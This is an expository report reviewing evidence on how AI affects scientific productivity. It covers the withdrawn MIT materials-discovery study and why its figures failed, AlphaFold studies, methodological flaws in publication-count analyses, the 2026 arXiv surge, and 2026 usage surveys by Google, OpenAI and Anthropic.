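In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported a trial that randomly gave working scientists an AI tool and counted their discoveries. For about six months, economists believed that this trial, which bench science still lacks, had been run. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, but by then its figures had reached newspapers, a central bank and the United States Congress.

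### The claimed experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly trained a neural network on known materials. Scientists entered the properties they wanted in a new material, and the network proposed compounds likely to have them, much as MatterGen does for crystals.

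By his account, the company randomly assigned 221 teams, with 1,018 scientists, to three waves. The first wave got the tool in May 2022 and the others followed at intervals of about six months, so he could compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it. This design, which economists call a staggered introduction, is respectable, and companies often introduce software in stages anyway.

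He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes containing the new compounds. The extra materials and patents appeared after five or six months, and the extra prototypes after more than a year. The best tenth of scientists raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing the tool's bad suggestions.

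### Why it was persuasive

Other studies of AI in science usually measure one stage of research. This one seemed to follow the same scientists from a tool to a tested material, then to a patent and a prototype, so it appeared to show how much of a gain in discovery remains after the later bottlenecks. Its reported 44% rise in discoveries and 17% rise in new products suggested that a 10% rise in discoveries leads to roughly a 4% rise in new products. No other study offered such a ratio, and Toner-Rodgers called his results the "first causal evidence of AI's impact on real-world R&D".

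The study also fitted what careful readers already suspected, that AI systems propose many useless materials. It acknowledged this and quoted Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism of GNoME, so its finding that experts gained most by picking out the good suggestions sounded right. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, points out that the results went against the views of the student's two best-known mentors. David Autor, who hoped that AI would narrow gaps between workers, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who doubted that it would raise productivity much, both praised the paper.

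Some people believed the study without reading it. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector, a materials scientist admits that he saw the press coverage but did not open the preprint, because it seemed unsurprising that researchers with AI became more productive.

### What MIT found, and what it would not say

The first serious challenge came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and he wondered why a company inventing so many materials would keep quiet about it. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate and took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February.

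MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It gives no details, because student privacy law and MIT policy bar the university from disclosing the outcome of the review. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they went public because the paper was influencing projections of how AI would affect science.

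MIT asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn, and arXiv has since done so. Normally only an author can request this. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he had not. MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering the paper. According to The BS Detector, Toner-Rodgers's website said the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it, so it may have been partway to publication.

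It is still unclear whether any real data existed. Dugan and Lahart report that Corning and 3M, the only two American companies Elkan could think of that employed enough materials scientists, both deny having run the experiment or shared data. In January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, and the organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement allowing him to use them, after the company tried to pull out. He did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment. Even if his account is true, nobody else can check the data, so the study cannot be used as evidence.

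### Signs that the figures were wrong

Outside readers found many warning signs in the preprint, starting with the company. The BS Detector argues that hardly any firm employs over 1,000 people solely on materials discovery, and that none of the candidates fits the roughly even split the paper describes: 32% of the scientists working on metals, 25% on biomaterials, 24% on polymers and 19% on ceramics and glasses. It also seemed odd that a company would run a large randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a student just starting his doctorate.

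The measurements were suspicious too. Toner-Rodgers scored the quality of each material by how close its properties came to target values, such as a refractive index. According to the blog post, laboratories often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to one number. He measured novelty by comparing atomic structures, which is difficult even for specialists, and reported one tidy distribution for very different kinds of material. Comparing structures this way works only for crystals, which he put at 64% of the materials. But only about half of his scientists worked on metals, ceramics and glasses, and he reported that the metals specialists made the fewest discoveries. Many of the crystals would therefore have had to come from polymers and biomaterials, which is hard to believe.

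Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which rarely happens in a real trial. The reported 17% gain in prototypes is an example. The paper gives an average of 0.20 prototypes per scientist a year, or at most about 800 over the four years of data. If half came from scientists with the tool and half from scientists without it, and prototypes are independent rare events, the standard error of the comparison would be about 7%. A 17% gain would then be a little over two standard errors. The BS Detector notes that the paper reported a p-value below 0.001, which requires more than three. At least one appendix table also marks an estimate as significant at the 1% level when it would fail the 5% test.

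The timetable is another problem. If the waves began in May 2022 and came six months apart, every team had the tool by about May 2023. But the headline figures cover February to June 2024, the last five months of data. By then, even the last wave was past the five or six months after which the extra materials were said to appear, so the paper's design leaves no comparison group for those months.

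Differences between earlier drafts might have raised doubts about the study sooner. Dugan and Lahart compared a draft from April 2024 with one from September and found that the number of teams had fallen from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation that the tool had taken over had fallen from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

Most of these checks could be done without confidential information, but they took someone who knew materials science or had time to redo the arithmetic. Most early readers were economists who saw a polished paper with a familiar design.

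### How far the figures travelled

In November 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). That month the author presented the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. The Wall Street Journal, *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and The Decoder covered it. The Decoder later reported the reversal in *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

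Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* also lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, among those that referred to the study. The two documents it links to are dated 1 April and 27 March 2025, after MIT had started its review in February but before it had made its doubts public. Confidentiality protected the student, but it also let the figures spread for about three more months.

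Not every online record of the study is marked as withdrawn. A recording of one of Toner-Rodgers's talks is now titled *(WITHDRAWN) Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* and links to MIT's statement. But in January 2026 the economics catalogue EconPapers still showed the paper's abstract, including the 44%, 39% and 17% figures, without any warning.

It is unclear how many authors still cite the study as genuine. Discredited papers often keep attracting citations. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of retracted papers from all fields and found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper in the sample had one. This study was far more famous than a typical retracted paper, which could raise or lower its citations, since more people have seen the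 claim but more have also heard that it was discredited. When a forecast or policy paper gives a figure of 44% more discoveries, it is worth checking the source.

### AlphaFold and the scientists most exposed to it

Research on AI's effect on whole groups of scientists has continued with data that others can check. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare the publications and citations of structural biologists, whose main job was finding the protein shapes that AlphaFold 2 can predict, with those of life scientists in other fields.

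Structural biologists did not publish more papers after AlphaFold 2 became available. Their new projects gained 10% more citations, they published 4% more in high-impact journals, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. The gap between highly cited and less cited researchers widened, and highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use AlphaFold successfully in their research. Lead authors on protein structure papers also became more experienced on average, which may mean fewer young scientists get to lead such work.

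The flat paper count is consistent with the small gains that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found among researchers who built on AlphaFold. Yu averages over everyone in the field, including those who did not use the tool, so a 2.5% rise among those who did would hardly show.

The citation gain and the flat output both call for some caution. Scientists may cite a paper because it involves a fashionable tool, so 10% more citations need not mean 10% more useful knowledge. Life scientists in other fields also used AlphaFold, and any benefit they got would make its effect on structural biologists look smaller than it was.

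Yu's finding on inequality resembles the withdrawn paper's most striking claim, that the strongest scientists gain most. The two do not confirm each other, because an invented result can resemble a true one, especially if its author made it up to sound plausible. The pattern also does not hold for every tool. The manuscript experiment by Wang and colleagues and the field experiments with programmers found larger gains among less cited or less experienced people.

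If Yu's pattern applies to research-capable models, a vetting scheme that admits mostly established scientists would preserve a larger share of the scientific benefit than of the users. If the pattern is closer to what Wang and colleagues found, the scheme would shut out the people who gain most.

### What is known about firms

Yu's study does not replace the withdrawn one, because it covers a scientific field, mostly through the field's papers, and has no data on what happens inside a company between a discovery and a product.

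The remaining evidence on firms is limited and uneven. The drug companies' reports on Claude and the rentosertib case mostly lack a comparison group, and the randomised evidence from workplaces covers programmers, whose output is easier to count than a chemist's. The data that Hill and Stein used on early drug development omit the tests that companies keep private.

There is good reason to think that AI speeds up particular tasks in company laboratories, but no reliable estimate of how many more materials, patents or products result. The study's withdrawal does not show that the effect is small. The true increase in materials discovered could be higher than the preprint's 44% or close to zero. Estimates that relied on the preprint should now rest only on their other evidence.

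The study's withdrawal most affects estimates of the value to society. Its ratio of 17 to 44 was the only available number for converting extra discoveries into extra products within one organisation. Without it, an analyst has to assume how strongly later stages hold a project back, and assuming 10% gives a very different answer from assuming 60%.

Even if the study had been genuine, it would have provided little evidence about deployment restrictions, because it compared scientists who had a specialised model with scientists who had none, rather than with scientists who had a weaker substitute.

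Company laboratories remain the best place to run the missing trial, because they record projects from the first idea to the prototype and can introduce software in waves. But they have a reason to publicize successes and keep failures quiet. A credible study would need a named company, a plan registered before the results, and an outside team with access to the raw records. According to Dugan and Lahart, MIT's economists are now discussing closer checks on the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

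## Publication records: more papers, and what they show

Scientific papers are public, unlike companies' laboratory records, so anyone can count them. Publication records cover millions of researchers, far more than any trial could, but they rarely show who used AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model. Researchers comparing AI users with other scientists therefore have to infer who used AI, and mistakes in doing so can look like an effect of AI.

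### How researchers infer who used AI

Some researchers look for traces of AI in the wording of papers. They collect abstracts from before ChatGPT, have a language model rewrite them, and compare how often each word appears in the two versions. They then use software to estimate how much of a new abstract resembles the rewritten text, and flag the paper if that share exceeds a threshold.

This method misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, and those who use AI for code or analysis but write the abstract themselves. It can't identify which authors of a multi-author paper used AI, and it can misclassify ordinary changes in style as AI use. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested for shifts in scientific writing at false starting dates between 2018 and 2021, and often found shifts in the same direction as the one after ChatGPT's release. The shift after the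 release was larger in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Other researchers train a classifier to identify papers that use AI methods, such as neural networks, from their titles and abstracts. It would identify a paper by a geologist who trains a network on earthquake data, but miss one by a geologist who asks ChatGPT for advice and doesn't mention it.

### More papers per author

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI use in the wording of 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), dated January 2018 to June 2024. They excluded the core areas of AI research from their productivity measurements because those areas were growing fast for other reasons.

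The team dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first flagged paper. It then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters' monthly output with that of similar authors with no flagged papers. Relative to that group, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

On bioRxiv, the gain was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia and 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English. Older, weaker models already provide that help, so a biology filter on the newest model would remove little of it.

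Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether polished writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among papers flagged for it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

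The reversal shows that editors can no longer rely on complex prose as a sign of careful work. It doesn't show that papers written with AI are worse on average, or that the extra papers are the weak ones.

### Why a first flag makes authors look productive

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) describes a serious flaw in the estimated gain in output. If AI did nothing for productivity and the detector flagged one paper in five at random, an author of two papers would have a 36% chance of being flagged at least once, and an author of ten papers would have an 89% chance. Flagged authors would therefore look more productive than unflagged ones.

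Kusumegi and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each author with his or her own past, but the timing of the first flag can cause the same problem. Suppose an author writes one paper in half of all months and three in the other half, at random. The same useless detector flags something in 20% of the one-paper months and 49% of the three-paper months (1 − 0.8³), so the first flag tends to fall in a three-paper month. The month before it had no flag, so it was probably a one-paper month. Later months may or may not have flags, so they average the usual two papers.

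| Month | Chance that it was a three-paper month | Average papers |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first flag | 39% | 1.78 |
| First flag | 71% | 2.42 |
| Any later month | 50% | 2.00 |

Output seems to rise by 12%, from 1.78 to 2.00, although nothing about the author has changed. Comparing with authors the detector never flags doesn't cancel this jump, because all of their months, early and late, had to pass without a flag. This error is called stopping-time selection, because the output being measured helps determine when the measurement starts.

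Renault and colleagues rebuilt the study from arXiv's records and found an average gain of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43% more papers. They then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. Flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. Applying the AI detector to a period that ended before ChatGPT existed gave 0.11. Renault and colleagues argue that this design can't show that AI raises productivity, but they don't claim that AI leaves productivity unchanged.

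### What the reply settles

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the error is real but argue that it explains only part of their result. Its size depends on how often the detector flags papers, so they flagged papers at random at the detector's own rate of 14.7%. The AI detector still gave a higher estimate than the random flags, by 0.119 on the logarithmic scale, or about 13%.

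They call the error small relative to the gain they measured, but this test suggests otherwise. Their original arXiv estimate of 36.2% is 0.31 on the same scale, so if the two analyses are comparable, random flags would reproduce about three-fifths of it. They reply that the random flags exaggerate the error, because if AI does raise output, even a random flag will tend to pick out AI users in their productive months. This is plausible, but they don't show how much of the three-fifths it accounts for.

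Better evidence comes from an analysis that needs no adoption date. It relates each author's output in one quarter to the signs of AI in that author's papers from the previous quarter, so a busy quarter can't inflate its own measure of AI use. Authors wrote more after quarters in which their papers showed more signs of AI. A placebo test repeated the analysis on 2020–2022, mostly before ChatGPT, when the detector could pick up little except ordinary variation in style. The estimates were negative and not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that the test was precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one found in the later period.

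Two other analyses estimate the gain. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 wrote 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25.1% more under a stricter threshold. The same comparison on earlier data showed almost no change. Because the first analysis has no control group, a general rise in submissions could explain some of the increase. When the team compared newly flagged authors with equally productive authors not yet flagged, the gain was about 7%. The team considers this a lower bound, since some of the comparison authors later used AI.

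The dating error doesn't account for the whole association, but the true gain is probably well below the original 36%. Kusumegi and colleagues also say that the reply doesn't settle whether AI caused the extra papers. A scientist with a new grant may write more for a year and use AI to keep up, and a lag of one quarter would not remove that effect. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more signs of AI in papers whose first authors post preprints often, which could mean that AI raises output or that prolific authors adopt it sooner.

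### Three times as many papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a classifier to identify papers with AI among their methods. They applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Against experts' labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which accounts for both papers wrongly flagged and papers missed. If the two error rates are equal, one in eight flagged papers doesn't use AI, and the classifier misses one in eight of those that do.

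The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Principal component analysis, a routine way of summarising data with many variables, was among the most common techniques. Much of what counts as AI here therefore has little in common with a research-capable model.

Scientists with at least one paper flagged as using AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those with none, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But prolific scientists have more chances to write an AI paper. If each paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers has about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with fifteen about 11%.

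Hao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in their supplement, matching 11,019 scientists who first published with AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year. Most of the threefold gap therefore disappears when the two groups start out alike, and the remaining difference could still reflect the AI users' better-funded laboratories or greater ambition.

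### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Hao and colleagues also reported that AI narrows the range of scientific research. They used a language model to map the papers so that those with similar content lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the availability of data, because AI papers are most common on topics with plentiful data.

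Their abstract claims that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but they only compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could cluster on a few topics without any other topic losing attention. Papers that mention neural networks may also lie closer together simply because they share vocabulary. The distance to the farthest paper is a fragile measure too, although a second measure, of how evenly the papers are spread, gave the same answer.

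Other evidence points towards more variety. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that publications using AI score higher on a creativity scale that includes new combinations of existing ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors with flagged papers cited more books and more recent work, and did not favour famous papers. Studies of structural biology after AlphaFold also reach different conclusions about breadth. Scientists can read more widely and still choose similar topics, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

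The effect may also change as models improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists keep to them, and only very capable AI leads them to explore. If that is right, a pattern found mostly in older machine learning is a poor guide to the effects of the models that developers now restrict.

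### The surge of 2026

Preprint submissions rose sharply in 2026, most of all in mathematics. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counts monthly entries in 20 of arXiv's subject lists. The mathematics list had 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025.

To find out how much of the rise was specific to mathematics, they built a weighted average of other lists that had closely tracked the mathematics list from 2018 to 2025. The average predicted 42,113 entries for 2026, and mathematics was 11.9% above that. Of the 15 lists they could test this way, mathematics departed furthest from its prediction, relative to earlier prediction errors. The 11.9% isn't an estimate of AI's contribution, because the method removes whatever raised submissions in every field, including any general effect of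 AI, and can't separate AI from other changes that affected only mathematics.

Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, looks for dates when growth in arXiv submissions changed, without using AI detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the historical rate, so the first years of ChatGPT brought no visible change. Modest gains for individual authors would not have shown up in that total, which would rise by only 3% if a fifth of authors each wrote 15% more papers.

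From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. The increase began a few months after companies released models that can work through long tasks with little supervision. It was largest in fields where people can do the whole study at a desk. In theoretical particle physics, growth in submissions rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. AI use explains the growth in mathematics less well, because mathematicians had the lowest use of a popular AI coding agent in the only available survey, yet submissions in their field grew the most.

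Submissions in quantitative biology fell by 3.4%. The decline seems to have begun in 2025, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the restrictions on biology don't appear to be the cause. The category is also small, with 249 papers in September 2026, and biologists have their own preprint site, bioRxiv.

### Listings, papers and knowledge

Nee and colleagues distinguish between listings, papers and knowledge. A listing is an entry in a subject list, and one paper can appear in several lists, so adding the lists together counts some papers more than once. Double counting hardly matters in mathematics, where the number of distinct papers rose by 33.6%. The number of authors rose by only 17.2%, so the number of papers per author also rose. Neither figure measures how many of the new proofs are correct, original or useful.

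Knowledge could grow far more slowly than the number of papers. Suppose mathematicians post 1,000 papers in one year, of which 90% contain a correct new result, and 1,335 the next year, of which 70% do. The number of correct new results would rise only 4%, from 900 to about 935. If the share fell to 65%, the number would drop to about 868. Nobody has measured these shares, but mathematicians could estimate them by grading a random sample of papers from both years without knowing the dates.

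Extra papers also take up reviewers' time. Nee and colleagues point out that if researchers write twice as many papers and reviewers' hours stay the same, each paper gets half the scrutiny. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI increases the number of studies but also makes their errors more alike and leaves more null results unreported. In the model, total knowledge falls once AI use passes a certain level. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody knows whether real fields are above or below that level.

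Contaldi's own paper shows how much time AI can save in producing a manuscript. Under Contaldi's direction, Claude Opus 5.5 gathered the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

The number of papers is a reasonable measure of project output in fields such as mathematics, where the paper contains the whole result, as long as authors don't lower their standards for what they post. It is a weaker measure in biology, where much of the work happens in a wet lab. In any field, someone has to check a sample of the papers before the count can be used to measure discoveries.

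## Surveys and usage records from AI companies

Counts of papers show only what scientists finished, while companies that sell general AI assistants can also see which parts of the work scientists hand over to AI. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a report combining usage records with a survey. The reports cover far more scientists than most trials do, but they have no comparison group, and each company was studying its own product.

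### Who is in the samples

Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind, filtered about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini to keep only scientific work. With MIT FutureTech, a research group, they also compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and surveyed 637 scientists.

Liao and colleagues studied academics who had applied for a free ChatGPT plan. 智东西, a Chinese technology site, reports in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) that about 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by November. The analysis covers 1,819 of the plan's first users, who sent an average of about 320 scientific messages each. Only 251 of them, about one in seven, answered the survey.

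Anthropic's records cover only personal subscriptions, from 2 August to 30 September 2026. They leave out accounts that employers buy for their staff and sessions that other software started automatically. A drug company that connects Claude to its own systems would not appear in them.

| | Google, September | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | 15 million interactions before filtering for science | About 580,000 scientific messages | 207,049 research sessions |
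| Users recorded | Gemini users in all occupations, then filtered | 1,819 academics on a free plan | Personal subscribers |
| Survey | 637 scientists from online panels | 251 of the 1,819 academics | 528 scientists who already use AI, mostly in life and health sciences |

None of the surveys drew a random sample of scientists. Online panels may attract frequent AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. OpenAI's participants had applied to get ChatGPT, and Anthropic's respondents were already active AI users. All three surveys probably overstate how much the average scientist gains from AI.

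### Sorting conversations without reading them

Scientists' conversations with an assistant can contain unpublished results, so OpenAI and Anthropic had software sort them instead of people. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, describes the method:

1. A language model goes through the transcript of a session and decides whether it is scientific research.
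2. A second classifier assigns the session to one field, one subfield and one task from a fixed list.
3. The research team keeps only these labels.
4. The team publishes a figure only if it covers enough different accounts.

If a chemist asked Claude to remove faulty readings from a set of measurements, the team would see labels such as "chemistry" and "data cleaning" but nothing about the compound.

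The fixed list is SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 318 subfields. Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors, created it with Cristian Alamos. They used a language model to describe scientific work in the style of the US government's catalogue of occupations, then checked the result against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. SciNet also estimates how much time researchers spend on each task, and the comparisons with working time below use these estimates rather than recorded hours.

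Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. It identified the correct field in 83%, the subfield in 74% and the task in 69%. Half of the transcripts still contained the wording of the label, and without those, accuracy on tasks fell to 64%. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so accuracy on them may be lower.

Errors in the task label do less harm to broad comparisons, because a session still counts as data analysis if the classifier confuses cleaning data with plotting it. The correlations in the report changed by no more than 0.04 when Anthropic kept only the roughly 60% of sessions the classifier labeled most confidently. But this check would miss the classifier's confident mistakes.

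OpenAI's team also saw only the labels, not the messages or ChatGPT's answers. Outside researchers object that this leaves no way for a person to check the sorting, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage. Google removed personal and educational conversations, kept only those from occupations where research is concentrated, and then picked out the scientific work among them.

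### Heavy use for analysis and writing

Anthropic compared the share of sessions devoted to each kind of work with the share of research time scientists spend on it. The table shows four of the eight categories. Claude here means the chat interface and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
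|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of scientists' Claude use as it does of their time, and drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products. Data gathering's share of use is less than half its share of their time, and is especially low for data that people have to collect physically, such as clinical or biochemical measurements.

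Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task in principle. The highest-rated fifth of tasks made up two to four times as large a share of Claude use as of research time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical work. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as the activities that matter most to their results.

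These shares measure how often scientists use Claude for a task, which can differ from how much it helps. A quick grammar check and a day-long analysis each count as one session. One conversation that leads to a good hypothesis could help science more than a hundred drafts, but it would still count as one session in a small category.

ChatGPT usage shows a different pattern from Claude usage. In the study by Liao and colleagues, reading and learning accounted for 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing for 27%. In an earlier OpenAI report, fewer scientists used ChatGPT for analysis and calculation than for any other category of use, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), whereas analysis is the largest category for Claude. Part of the difference may arise because Liao and colleagues weighted each scientist equally, while Anthropic counted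 sessions, which gave heavy users more influence. The two products may also attract different people. One company's records are therefore a poor guide to what scientists in general use AI for.

The reports' figures on research ideas also seem to disagree, but they measure different things. OpenAI found that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages, or about 1% of the average participant's total. The Claude figure is the share of sessions devoted to ideas, which was only 4.2%. Both can be true if many scientists use AI for ideas only occasionally.

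Scientists supplied a specific question in about 35% of the messages about ideas, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in another 36%, and asked it to propose the question in only about 23%. The records don't show what happened to the ideas afterwards. 许 reports that Chris Liao considers it an open question how many end up in papers.

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. This suggests that scientists supervise difficult work more closely. The other two-thirds of answers were not necessarily good, because scientists may have given up on them or corrected them by hand without sending another message.

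### Laboratory and computational fields

Fields with more researchers generally have more Claude sessions, but computer science, mathematics and statistics have more than their size would predict, and chemistry and medicine have fewer. The gap is widest in Claude Code, where computer scientists account for 32.7% of research sessions, though they make up 4.3% of the world's researchers. Researchers in laboratory-based physical sciences, including much of materials research, also use Claude relatively little.

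Researchers in some parts of biology, including computational biology and computational neuroscience, use Claude heavily. The amount of desk work in a subfield therefore seems to predict use better than whether it studies living things. Robotics is a partial exception, because its researchers work with physical machines but still use Claude a lot.

The ease of checking an answer also matters. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematical proof can be checked against formal rules, while a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, are often too expensive, and are much harder to build for animal work.

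Usage records from general assistants also omit much of the AI that laboratory scientists use. In Google's survey, scientists reported using specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the tasks scientists do with general assistants and those they do with specialised models. Scientists use general assistants for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and generating data.

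They conclude that the two are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. If so, a biologist who loses the assistant also gets less out of AlphaFold. Little overlap is only weak evidence of this, because two tools can do separate jobs without helping each other. A stronger test would be whether biologists ran fewer structure predictions after losing an assistant.

### Hours saved

The scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. OpenAI's respondents estimated that AI let them work about 1.9 times as fast at the same quality. They thought that without it, coding would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long.

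The two estimates are compatible, since a scientist working at 1.9 times the normal speed would do about 15 hours' worth of work in eight, saving seven. But both could be wrong in the same direction, because both come from people judging their own speed, and most of these people like AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. In METR's first trial, for example, programmers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

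Checking AI output also takes up some of the saved time. Among the scientists in Google's survey who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left, unless the seven-hour estimate already subtracted checking time. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited their value.

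The seven-hour figure also compares using AI with using no AI. None of the three surveys seems to have measured how many of those hours scientists would still save with a weaker assistant.

OpenAI also reported that 98% of its respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 people who answered had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the figure is a forecast about a hypothetical case. About half expected AI to bring the discovery forward by three to six years, which would require the whole project, including the experiments, to run about 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. This could happen if AI improves a lot, but the respondents' current speed at coding and writing is little evidence that it will.

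### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In Google's survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Both results are what one would expect if AI speeds up ideas and analysis more than laboratory work.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and an assistant increases its list of candidates from 20 to 40. The laboratory still tests ten. As with predicted crystals, it makes more discoveries only if the assistant helps it choose better hypotheses, test them faster, or plan experiments that would otherwise fail, since each failed experiment uses up one of the ten tests.

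The survey can't show that AI caused the backlog. It had no comparison group of scientists without AI, and a shortage of money or staff would also leave more hypotheses untested. The figures also cover scientists in many fields, so they can't be used to estimate the backlog in a virology laboratory. They are still consistent with the AlphaFold studies, which found more research on neglected proteins but no visible change in drug development.

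Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, alongside more insights from other fields. A backlog full of safe questions would be less valuable scientifically than its length suggests. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, worries that using AI to find ideas could concentrate research on popular topics, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

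### Why low use in biology is hard to interpret

Anthropic collected its records while Fable 5's biology filter was in place. The records don't show which biologists gave up or went elsewhere because of the filter and which had no need of an assistant.

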